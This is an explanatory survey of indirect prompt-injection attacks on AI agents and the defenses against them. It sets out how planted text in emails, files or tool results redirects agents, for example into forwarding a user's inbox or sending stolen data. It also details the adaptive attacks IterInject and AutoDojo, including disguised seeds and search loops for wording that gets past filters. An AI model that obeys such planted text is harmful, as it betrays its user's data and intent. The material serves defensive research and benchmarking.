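# Prompt-injection attacks that get past agent defenses without encoding

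## AI agents, injected instructions and the defenses against them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as an email client or a web browser and reading what they return, until it has finished a task for its user. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in an email, web page or file, and an agent that reads the text acts against its user's intention. Developers have responded with filters, special training and limits on what agents may do. Some attackers get around a filter by encoding the planted text so that the filter cannot read it but the model can. Others leave the text in plain language. They may revise it until it works, run an automated search for wording that an installed defense misses, or write false data that the agent treats as genuine.

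### One run of an agent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as a short algorithm. The user's request is o₀. At step i, the agent takes the latest observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If the action is a tool call, the environment (the mailbox, the files, the bank account) executes it and returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ), to the agent. If the action is a final answer, the run ends. Both the agent and the environment keep a memory of earlier steps, so an email the agent read at step 1 can still affect what it does at step 4.

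In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The agent finds the list, and the task is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent looks up the account name and reads the twenty most recent emails. One of them comes from an attacker and contains a request to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary, so the user sees a finished task and has little reason to look further.

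The attacker's text reached the agent at step 3, inside an ordinary tool result. The to-do list had arrived the same way at step 1. Both were instructions in emails, but the agent was right to follow the to-do list because the user had asked it to. A rule against acting on anything found in an email would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from doing the user's task.

Nothing in a language model's input establishes which text the model should follow. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, attribute this to the model receiving a single stream of tokens (words and word fragments) with no built-in boundaries. Developers put separators between the user's request and the tool results, but the model still processes everything as one sequence, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Landscape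 of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Planted text can also imitate the trusted parts. An attack can't be identified by its wording alone, either. In an example from Hines and colleagues, a request to transfer fifty dollars to some account is harmless when the user types it but an attack when it appears in a document.

### The threat model

Most research on indirect prompt injection assumes that the user is honest. In the notation above, o₀ is benign, and any later observation may contain the attacker's text. The tools are also assumed to do what the agent calls them to do and return what they find. The attacker cannot change the model, the developer's standing instructions, or any defense the operator has installed, but can write to at least one source that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or an incoming email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly draws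 the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. This separates indirect injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to misuse the model.

The attacker wants the agent to make a tool call that the user never requested, such as forwarding the inbox, or to change a detail in a call that the user did request, such as the account a bill is paid to. Planted text can cause this in two ways. In instruction injection, the model mistakes the text for an instruction. In agent data injection, the model mistakes it for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender or a record of an earlier tool call, and so makes an error while carrying out the user's request.

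Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor which defense is running. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker knows the user's prompt and the template that assembles the model's input. Readers need to know which assumption a paper makes to interpret its success rates.

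### Four classes of defense

A defender can intervene in the prompt, in the tool results, in the model's training, or in the actions that follow.

Spotlighting is a prompt-level defense that changes how untrusted text looks inside the prompt without changing the model. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three versions. Delimiting places special symbols before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding rewrites the entire document in a code such as Base64, which a strong model can read and which looks different from the rest of the prompt.

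Hines and colleagues tested these defenses on 1,000 documents, each with a planted request to reply with a single keyword. On a summarization task with GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting cut the attack's success by about half. Datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero, but decoding mistakes made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks. The tests used 2023 models and one very simple attack, and Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into the planted text. Google's researchers later studied a variant for email that inserts a marker every eight characters, and concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. If so, the markers help more by disrupting particular wordings than by showing the model where a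 text came from.

PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a filter-based defense. It is a small classifier that labels text as an injection or as harmless before the agent sees it, and it takes much less compute to run than the agent's own model. Ma and colleagues install it by splitting each tool result into sentences, scoring every sentence, and deleting the ones it flags. The weakness of such classifiers is over-defense. They learn that certain words are common in attacks and then flag harmless sentences that contain them. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), an earlier version of the PIGuard paper, measured the problem with 339 harmless sentences built around words like "ignore". The existing open-source classifiers judged fewer than 60% of them correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. To reduce the bias, Li and Liu fed their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary one at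 a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word that the classifier flagged revealed a bias, and they added about 1,000 harmless sentences containing such words to the training data.

Meta-SecAlign is a model-level defense, which means that it changes the model's weights. Chen and colleagues give the model thousands of inputs in which the user's request and the untrusted data occupy separately labeled fields, and the data field contains a stray instruction. In one of their examples the user wants a recipe for a named dish, and the data field holds the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga. Training rewards the recipe over the answer about yoga. The method is direct preference optimization, which minimizes

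−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the input with the stray instruction, y⁺ is the answer to the user, y⁻ is the answer to the stray instruction, π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The quantity falls as the model favors the answer to the user more strongly than the original model did.

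The position of the injected instructions in the training examples strongly affects how well the defended agent works. SecAlign, the predecessor of this method, always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's own request. After training with injections in that fixed position, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, completed 15.5% of its tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark described below. When Chen and colleagues put about half of the injections at the start instead, the model completed 84.5%, compared with 59.8% without any defense. This version of the training also reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9%.

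Progent is a system-level defense that checks the agent's tool calls instead of judging the text. A language model derives a list of rules from the user's task, and Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. In the to-do example, no rule allows the agent to send email, so the call that would forward the inbox fails however persuasive the planted text is. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. It does not cover attacks that need only permitted calls.

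Papers define these classes differently. Ma and colleagues use three families, and count training a model to ignore the data channel as system-level but training it to rank messages by authority as prompt-level. Chen and colleagues use only two classes, model-level and system-level, and the second includes filters, defensive prompts and limits on actions. Wang and colleagues sort defenses by text, model and execution. These differences affect which defenses a finding applies to. The four system-level defenses that Ma and colleagues tested (Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE) all constrain what the agent does or where its data may flow, so the results for that family don't apply to a trained model like Meta-SecAlign.

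### AgentDojo and its scores

Most of the figures in this field come from one test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, fills them with invented data, and gives agents about 70 tools. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to an attacker's account. Within each environment, it pairs every user task with every injection task. The workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 pairs, and Slack, travel and banking add 105, 140 and 144, for a total of 629 security cases. The injected text appears inside otherwise normal content, in places where an outsider could plausibly write.

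A short program determines whether an attack worked by checking the state of the simulated environment after the run, for example whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

AgentDojo has remained in use as models changed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the benchmark's four environments. The benchmark has also grown, to more than 900 combinations according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Ma and colleagues used only 389 cases. They left out the workspace environment because its long documents caused agents to complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of the cases. AgentDojo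 results from two papers may therefore measure different things.

Two scores matter most. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Suppose a small test bed has 10 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, hence 50 security cases, and three versions of the same agent produce these invented results:

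| Version of the agent | Attacks that succeed | ASR | User tasks completed without attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20 of 50 | 40% | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Deletes every tool result | 0 of 50 | 0% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Deletes suspected injections | 3 of 50 | 6% | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The agent that deletes every tool result has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, since the attacker's text never reaches the model. Nobody would deploy it, though, because it also deletes the legitimate data and so completes only the one task whose request already contained all the information needed.

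A defense can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero while also preventing the agent from completing many or all of its legitimate tasks, so ASR alone can be misleading. Ma and colleagues found that, on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced the ASR of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero but also lowered clean utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, from 89.5% to 54.4%. They also cite a test of CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each piece of data came from, on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, where both ASR and clean utility were zero for every model. CaMeL depends on policies written for each environment, so the zeros may be due more to missing policies than to its design.

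A low attack success rate (ASR) can be due to the model rather than the defense. The standard attack succeeds against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases without a defense, so any defense added to it will look effective. Weak models can also have a low ASR. In the original AgentDojo tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 34% of user tasks and 8% of attacks against it succeeded, while GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks and 48% of attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had redirected them. A defense's ASR is therefore informative only when compared with the ASR of the same model without the defense.

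### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses the same injection against every defense. AgentDojo's standard attack is static because the benchmark inserts the attacker's goal into one fixed template. An adaptive attack changes based on how the target or its defense responds. A black-box attacker sees only the target's outward behavior, while a white-box attacker also has the model's weights and gradients and can compute which changes to the text would help.

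Changing the wording of an injected instruction can affect its success rate enough to make adaptation worthwhile. Debenedetti and colleagues tested four fixed phrasings of the same goals on GPT-4o. Three of them each worked in fewer than 6% of cases, and the fourth worked in about 48%. Choosing the most successful of the four for each case raised the rate to about 58% without any new wording.

The same authors argue that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops a particular attack but is not robust. For instance, a filter can learn the stock phrases in a benchmark's template and score perfectly until someone rephrases it. Ma and colleagues recall the same problem in earlier computer vision research, where many defenses for image classifiers looked strong against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. They add that a 2020 study broke thirteen defenses whose own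 developers had already run adaptive tests. The value of an adaptive evaluation therefore depends on the effort put into the attack. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated optimization, while defenders and benchmarks still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

### What counts as encoding

Encoding changes how a message is written, using a rule that anyone who knows it can reverse. Base64, for example, writes any data with a set of 64 common characters, and turns the sentence "The library opens at nine." into `VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4=`. A filter that looks for the word "library" finds nothing there, but a capable language model can recover the sentence. Ciphers and invisible characters can also hide text from a filter but not from the model. This doesn't always work, because a filter may be trained on encoded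 text. Li and Liu, for example, included Base64 among the 17 injection formats they added to their classifier's training data. Defenders also use encoding, and the third version of spotlighting encodes the whole untrusted document.

A prompt-injection attack works without encoding when its content stays in readable text. If the attack arrives by email, for example, a person or a filter can read every word the agent acts on without decoding anything. Rephrased instructions and false invoices laid out like real ones both count as unencoded. When such an attack gets past a filter, the filter has read the text and classified it as harmless.

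## IterInject: rewriting an injection from diagnosed failures

An attacker who leaves an injection in plain language still has to find wording that the agent will act on. IterInject, a black-box attack that appeared in May 2026, automates that search. It plants an injection, runs the agent, classifies the outcome, and passes the result to the language model that writes the injections (the optimizer), which produces a new version.

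### The loop

Each search begins with an action the attacker wants, aₘ, and a seed, d. A seed in IterInject is a disguise, meaning a kind of text that the request could pass for, such as an error report. Some of the disguises go back to strategies from a public prompt-injection competition. Joining the seed to the attacker's goal gives the first injection:

p₀ = d ⊕ aₘ

The agent then works on its user's task with p₀ somewhere in the data it reads. A program called the diagnoser gives the outcome one of four labels, each with a value.

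| Label | Value | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | Carried out the attacker's action |
| Partial | 2 | Carried out part of it, for example retrieved data without sending it |
| Detected | 1 | Refused, or remarked that the text looked suspicious |
| Ignored | 0 | Showed no reaction to the injection |

The diagnoser follows fixed rules and uses no language model. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own check identifies the successes. The diagnoser then searches the agent's reply for words such as "cannot" or "injection" to separate detected attempts from ignored ones. This search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is crude, because an agent that apologizes for a missing file could count as having detected an attack. The diagnoser also passes on the agent's full reply and general advice, which is to make the request more persuasive after an ignored attempt and to disguise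 it differently after a detected one.

The optimizer model writes the next injection from all of this:

pᵢ₊₁ = M(pᵢ, fᵢ, H)

M is the optimizer model, pᵢ is the latest injection, fᵢ is its diagnosis, and H is the history of earlier injections on this seed with their diagnoses. M is an ordinary language model reading a prompt, so pᵢ₊₁ may be no better than pᵢ. Work on a seed stops at the first success, after a fixed number of trials, or after several trials in a row without beating the best value so far. On AgentDojo, the limits were seven trials and three in a row without improvement, with two more allowed once any trial had scored at least 1.

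Suppose the attacker wants an agent to look up a record and send it to an outside address. An invented run might go as follows:

- Trial 1: ignored (0).
- Trial 2: detected (1), a new best value.
- Trial 3: detected (1), no improvement.
- Trial 4: partial (2), because the agent looked up the record but did not send it.
- Trial 5: success (3).

The first four trials all failed, but the labels show that the fourth injection came close, which is a reason for keeping most of its wording when the optimizer model rewrites it. If the search had recorded only success or failure, all four trials would have looked equally bad.

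IterInject also learns which seeds to try. Each seed has a running total, S(d), which grows by the value the seed earns on each target, and the seeds with the highest totals go first on the next target. Untried seeds receive the average value for that target, so they do not fall behind merely because the search stopped before reaching them. When some seeds in a batch fail, the optimizer model writes a new one:

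d* = M_syn(σ, failures)

A fixed rule determines the strategy σ from the labels in the batch. If any attempt was partly successful, the strategy is to combine pieces of the failed seeds. If the agent detected most of the attempts and none scored well, the strategy is to use a different kind of disguise. The new seed joins the collection with the average value as its starting score.

The method allows encoding. One of the ten disguises in the AgentDojo runs encodes or obscures the request, and the advice after a detected attempt can include obscuring the text. The results by disguise show how much encoding or obscuring the text mattered.

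### Results on undefended agents

The AgentDojo test covered 102 pairs of a user task and an injection task, each with five of the benchmark's fixed prompts, for 510 cases per model. The static attack used those prompts unchanged. IterInject started from the same prompts and rewrote the ones that failed, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the optimizer.

| Target model | Static ASR | IterInject ASR | Cases won by rewriting |
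|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 30 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 76 |

The fixed prompts account for 443 of IterInject's 633 successes across the four models. The other 190 took an average of 2.3 rewrites and make up about 12% of the cases where the fixed prompts had failed.

IterInject's advantage over AgentVigil, an earlier attack that searches a tree of variants, is less consistent. AgentVigil scored well below IterInject on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (39.2%) but slightly above it on GLM-5.1 (18.2%), where the gap was about four cases in a single run. AgentVigil's code is not public, so IterInject's developers rebuilt it from the published description, and the rebuilt version may perform worse than the original.

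Nearly all the successes that came from rewriting started from readable text. Of these 190 successes, 8 used the disguise that encodes or obscures the request, 47 used a disguise modeled on a system notice, and 46 used a direct request with no disguise. The search stops at the first success in each case, which favors the disguises it tries early, so these counts are a poor ranking of the disguises.

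*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results on Qwen3.5-27B by environment. Rewriting added 15 successes in banking and 13 in Slack, but only 2 in the workspace and 1 in travel. The agent also completed the user's task in only about 62 of the 165 successful attacks, so in most of them the user would have had some sign of a problem. These figures add up to exactly the successes that IterInject's developers reported, so they are not an independent replication. *ContextLure* reports a lower overall ASR of 24.0%, apparently because it weights each environment by its size in the full benchmark, where the difficult workspace cases dominate. With that weighting, Han and colleagues' new attack reaches 33.8%, though it assumes an attacker who can read the user's earlier conversations with the agent.

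IterInject did better on InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool calls. The developers sampled 120 cases where the attacker wants a harmful action and 128 where the attacker wants to steal data. The combined ASR was 90.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 64.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, 44.8% on MiniMax-M2.7 and 33.1% on GLM-5.1. Stealing data takes two steps, and MiniMax-M2.7 often completed only the first. It retrieved the data in 75.0% of cases but sent it in only 44.5%. The paper's appendix gives higher totals, such as 150 of 248 cases (60.5%) for MiniMax-M2.7. Those totals match the retrieval rates, so they seem to include cases where the agent retrieved the data but didn't send it.

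Nearly all the InjecAgent successes came after the first trial, unlike those on AgentDojo. This is largely because the InjecAgent runs started with the attacker's bare instruction, which almost never worked, while the AgentDojo runs started with prompts that people had already refined.

### Seeds, extra trials and feedback

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports this explanation. The developers ran it on InjecAgent with Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the ASR for harmful actions and for complete data thefts.

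| Version of the attack | Harmful action | Data retrieved and sent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds without rewriting | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Rewriting without seeds | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Seeds and rewriting | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Seeds, rewriting and full history | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Good seeds alone worked better than rewriting alone. Together they produced more than the sum of their separate results, and the developers infer that rewriting works best on an injection that starts out well. That may be right, but the combined version also gets more trials. Trying ten seeds once each takes ten trials, and the optimizer model can revise a single instruction for up to ten trials. Combining the two allows up to a hundred. A fair test of the interaction would give every version the same number of trials.

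The full history hardly changed the result for harmful actions but nearly doubled complete thefts. A theft needs two actions in sequence, and the optimizer model can see from the history which earlier wording achieved the first. None of the four versions keeps the rewriting but removes the diagnosis, so the ablation doesn't show whether the labels help more than repeated rephrasing alone.

Other attacks offer better evidence about feedback. *VeriGrey* (2026) records which tools each injection caused the agent to call and uses this signal to focus on injections that look promising. Without it, average success fell from 70.7% to 59.6%, with a drop of 9.0 points on easy tasks and 21.7 on hard ones, which typically take more steps. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning and adds a second model that rewards partial progress. Removing the second model lowered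 success by only 2.5 points on an easy target. On a harder target, removing both the second model and the training lowered it by 19.2 points, but that figure does not separate their effects. Both results fit the reasoning behind IterInject's four labels, which is that a success signal that almost never appears does little to guide a search.

Later attacks have made the diagnosis more detailed. In *AutoPI*, by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), a language model reads the record of a failed run, picks one of a fixed set of failure modes, and explains its choice in a sentence. It leaves the remedy to the model that writes the injections, whereas IterInject's diagnoser also gives advice. Damianakis and Psounis also find that revising a strong seed succeeds in fewer attempts than trying many techniques in turn, and that revising a weak seed does worse, which agrees with the IterInject ablation.

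If the same judge both gives the graded feedback that guides the search and counts the successes, the search may end up optimizing for the judge's approval. *Divide and Inject* (2026) therefore uses two judges. The first decides whether the attack worked from the agent's actions and the final state of the environment, and only its verdict counts toward the ASR. The second scores failed attempts from 1 to 9 and writes suggestions for the next attempt.

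### Results on defended agents

The IterInject paper argues that static attacks fall short because they cannot adapt to an agent's defenses, but its tests with defenses switched on give limited evidence that IterInject can.

| Defense | Static ASR | IterInject ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that flags suspected injections | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 15.3% | 18.8% |

If these tests used the same 510 cases, as the percentages suggest, rewriting succeeded in about 4 more cases against the detector and 18 more against the delimiters. A tool filter, which withholds tools the user's task does not need, limited every attack to a 0.4% success rate, or about two cases.

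The developers may have rerun the whole search with each defense in place, or they may have reused injections that had worked on an undefended agent. The paper's appendix on AgentDojo lists the cases, models, trial limits and diagnostic rules but describes no separate search for the defended runs. If they reused the injections, the small gains show that wording tuned on an undefended agent transfers poorly to a defended one. If they reran the search, the gains show that a few rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model achieve little against a detector. In either case, the results don't demonstrate that IterInject gets past defenses or that the detector would withstand a more extensive search.

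In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested IterInject against two prompt-level defenses, delimiters and a standing instruction meant to prevent injection. They allowed it five trials per case. They used two benchmarks, Agent Security Bench, with 200 test cases, and OpenClaw-IPI, with 60. They built OpenClaw-IPI themselves, and it checks that the attacker's action took place. The table gives the average ASR over the two defenses.

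| Benchmark and target model | Fixed attack | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3% | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenClaw-IPI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.7% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| OpenClaw-IPI, Qwen3.5-Flash | 26.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |
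| OpenClaw-IPI, GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

IterInject beat the fixed attack in all six settings, by 2 to 19 points. This is better evidence that adaptation helps than the original paper provides, at least for prompt-level defenses. AgentVigil beat IterInject on Agent Security Bench but lost to it on OpenClaw-IPI, so neither attack is consistently stronger. Every figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise. Agent Security Bench also makes attacks easier, because its code forces the attacker's tool into every stage of the agent's work.

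The same study suggests that an attacker may not need feedback from the target. Hou and colleagues had a language model analyze successes and failures on a separate set of training cases and distill them into written strategies. Their attack used these to write one injection per test case, with no second try, and it beat IterInject in all six settings. Failures were useful mainly in combination with successes. On OpenClaw-IPI with DeepSeek-V4-Flash behind delimiters, strategies drawn from either failures or successes alone gave an ASR of 66.7%, while the full method, which used both, reached 81.7%. On Agent Security Bench, it made little difference whether the strategies came from failures, successes or both.

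### The Claude Code test

The developers also tried IterInject on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user asked the agent to read and summarize one text file, where the attacker had planted the injection. The nine attacker goals covered three levels of severity: leaking information, running something once, and making a lasting change to files or memory. The full method succeeded on five goals and partly succeeded on three. A bare instruction and a disguised injection written without feedback each succeeded on one.

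The test conditions favored the attacker. Claude Code was running MiniMax-M2.1 rather than a Claude model, so the test is weak evidence of how well a Claude model resists injection. IterInject's developers set the agent to approve every tool call automatically, which removed a person's chance to stop the attack. The optimizer model was Claude Opus 4.5, far stronger than the one in the AgentDojo runs. IterInject also had 39 seeds for each goal and up to ten trials per seed. Twelve of those seeds imitated Claude Code's internal messages, which the developers had learned by intercepting its traffic.

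A goal counted as achieved if any seed worked, so achieving five of the nine goals overstates how reliable the attack was. The easiest goal was to make the agent repeat a fixed phrase. Across the other eight goals, 13 of 312 combinations of seed and goal succeeded, or about 4%. Seeds tailored to Claude Code succeeded more often than general ones, at 8.3% against 2.3%.

The scoring raises a further doubt, because the diagnoser checked the file system for only three goals, none of which was among the five successes. For the rest, it applied rules to the agent's output. Some of the injections that the paper lists as successful at reading a protected file already contain text resembling that file and ask the agent to print it. If an agent merely repeated this sample, keyword rules might have scored a success even though nothing had leaked. The attack failed on all three goals that required a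 lasting change.

### Attention and a possible defense

To find out why some injections work, the developers examined the internal computation of Qwen3.5-27B on 90 AgentDojo cases: 28 successes, 30 partial successes and 32 failures. When a language model produces its next token, each layer assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much it draws on each of them. These are attention weights, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel units called heads. The developers added up the weights that fell on the injection:

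A(l, h) = Σₜ α(l, h, t)

The sum runs over the tokens t of the injection, and α(l, h, t) is the attention weight that head h in layer l gives to token t. In layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64, successful injections received more attention than failed ones, mostly in a handful of heads. Attention in those layers also rose between the first and last versions of an injection, which suggests that the rewriting produces wording that receives more attention, even though the optimizer model isn't given these weights.

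The developers intervened in the computation in three ways to test whether attention causes the agent to comply, since the correlation alone does not show this.

1. They blocked attention to the injection in five layers of the 31–47 range while the model generated its answer. This stopped the malicious tool call in 9 of the 28 successful cases. Blocking attention in early layers stopped 4, and in late layers 3.
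2. They swapped the model's internal state at the last token between the first and last versions of each injection. The behavior changed in only 1 of 28 cases in one direction and 2 of 28 in the other.
3. They added a constant to the attention scores for the injection before the model turned those scores into weights. Lowering the scores by 10 stopped 10 of the 28 successful attacks, and raising them by 10 turned 15 of the 32 failures into successes.

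The developers conclude that an injection competes for attention in these layers and that the model complies once the injection passes a threshold. They note in support that the model was confident in its next step in both successes and failures, and uncertain in the partial cases. The interventions show that attention in this range affects the outcome, but 19 of the 28 attacks still worked with the injection blocked in the five chosen layers, so the model must also take in the injected instruction elsewhere. Blocking these layers stopped five more attacks than blocking early layers. The swap changed the state of a single token, so its small effect is weak evidence that only attention matters.

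The analysis suggests that operators could defend an agent without retraining by lowering the attention scores of all untrusted text in these layers while the agent runs. They would need access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. In the experiment, the developers knew exactly which tokens belonged to the injection and suppressed only those, but a deployed defense would have to suppress the whole email or web page, including the facts the user asked for. The developers recorded only whether the malicious tool call appeared or disappeared, so the effect on clean utility is unknown.

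## AutoDojo: searching for an injection against an installed defense

IterInject's tests left open whether an attacker can search for wording that gets past a defense. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo to do that search. It runs every candidate injection against the complete agent with its defense on, so a candidate succeeds only if it gets past the defense and changes what the agent does. The first version of the paper, released in June 2026, covered three groups of simulated tasks. The current version covers six and presents AutoDojo as a benchmark for defenses.

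### What the attacker sees

IterInject's diagnoser reads the agent's reply, but an attacker using AutoDojo sees only successes. If the goal is to redirect payments, the attacker can count the payments that arrive but not the agents that read the text and ignored it. The attacker also cannot see the agent's tool calls or reasoning. The attacker does not know which defense is running, but can learn from public research what kind of wording each family of defenses tends to react to.

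The attacker doesn't know the user's request either. Agents working on quite different tasks may read the same hotel review, so a single planted text has to work on as many of them as possible. AutoDojo therefore gives each candidate x a score over a set C of user requests that all lead the agent to the planted text:

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out g in case c, given x], summed over every case c in C

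Here g is the attacker's goal, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent carries it out and 0 if it doesn't. With ten requests in C, a candidate scores between 0 and 10. The attacker may change only x, because rewriting the whole review or bill would look suspicious.

Adding up successes across requests turns yes-or-no outcomes into a graded score. A single success could be luck, but a candidate that succeeds on seven of ten requests is better than one that succeeds on two. AutoDojo needs less access to the agent than IterInject, which scores partial progress within a single run, but it needs many more runs.

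### One cycle of the search

AutoDojo works on one goal in one location at a time. It keeps a leaderboard of all the candidate injections so far and their scores. The first entries, or seeds, are AgentDojo's standard injection and the output of two existing adaptive attacks, TopicAttack and RLHammer.

The optimizer model then reads the top five entries and writes a diagnosis. It separates candidates with some successes from those with none, guesses what kind of defense would explain the pattern, and recommends a next step. It may change one element of a leading candidate, combine two candidates that partly work, or adapt one to the style of the surrounding document. If every score is zero, it tries an approach not yet on the leaderboard.

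In a second call, the optimizer model uses the diagnosis to write one new injection. AutoDojo places it in the document, runs the defended agent on the requests in C, and adds the injection and its score to the leaderboard. After six such cycles, the search returns the best new injection, even if a seed scored higher.

The following invented search has ten user requests.

| Step | Candidate | Score out of 10 | Best new candidate so far |
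|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Seed A, a blunt command | 0 | none |
| Start | Seed B, a gradual change of topic | 2 | none |
| Start | Seed C, from a trained attacker | 1 | none |
| 1 | B, adapted to the document's style | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Candidate 1 combined with C | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Candidate 1 with one element changed | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | A different approach | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Candidate 4 with one element changed | 5 | 6 |
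| 6 | Candidate 4 with another element changed | 7 | 7 |

The blunt command's score of zero suggests that a filter may be removing commands, but the model could also be resisting them. Candidates 2 and 3 don't improve on earlier results, so at step 4 a rule against repetition makes the optimizer model switch approach. The search returns candidate 6, which scores 7. If seed A had scored 8, the search would still return candidate 6, and AutoDojo's result would be worse than the static attack's.

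### Why six cycles can be enough

Ma and colleagues compare the procedure to an evolutionary search, in which candidates change at random and the fittest survive. Nearly all random changes to a paragraph are useless, so such a search would need many trials. AutoDojo instead uses a language model to choose the changes. The model starts with injections that have worked elsewhere and revises their wording based on which ones work against the installed defense, stating a reason for each change.

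Tests on an agent running GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, the classifier that deletes suspicious sentences, support the small budget. The attack success rate (ASR) was 26.0% after two cycles, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The ASR on banking and Slack tasks stopped rising by the sixth cycle, while most of the gain on travel tasks came later. The seeds don't account for the early success, since the standard injection had an ASR of zero against PIGuard and neither of the two adaptive attacks used as seeds exceeded 11.3%.

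The choice of optimizer model mattered little. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the default, reached an ASR of 28.0%, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 26.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 24.9%. The ASR fell to 23.4% when the optimizer model also received the reason each injection had failed and the scores PIGuard's classifier had given it. Ma and colleagues explain that the optimizer model then focused on passing the filter, and the resulting text no longer steered the agent. But the ASR on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when the attacker could tailor the injection to each user request and see the result.

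A banking goal can involve up to 16 user requests, so testing one candidate in each of the six cycles can take 96 runs of the agent, plus the runs that score the seeds. If AutoDojo tests every candidate on all of its requests, one defense takes about 2,300 runs across the three AgentDojo environments. That is manageable for a benchmark, but an attacker would need a lot of traffic.

### Results on GPT-4o-mini

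The study tests ten defenses and five main target models, with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the optimizer model. Three of its six task suites are AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, which have 389 security cases. The other three come from *AgentDyn*, which Li, Wen and colleagues built on the AgentDojo framework. These suites simulate GitHub, shopping and daily errands, and have 560 security cases and 60 user tasks that are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran only two of the five models on the *AgentDyn* suites.

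The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, which produced the study's most striking figures.

| Defense | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
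| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
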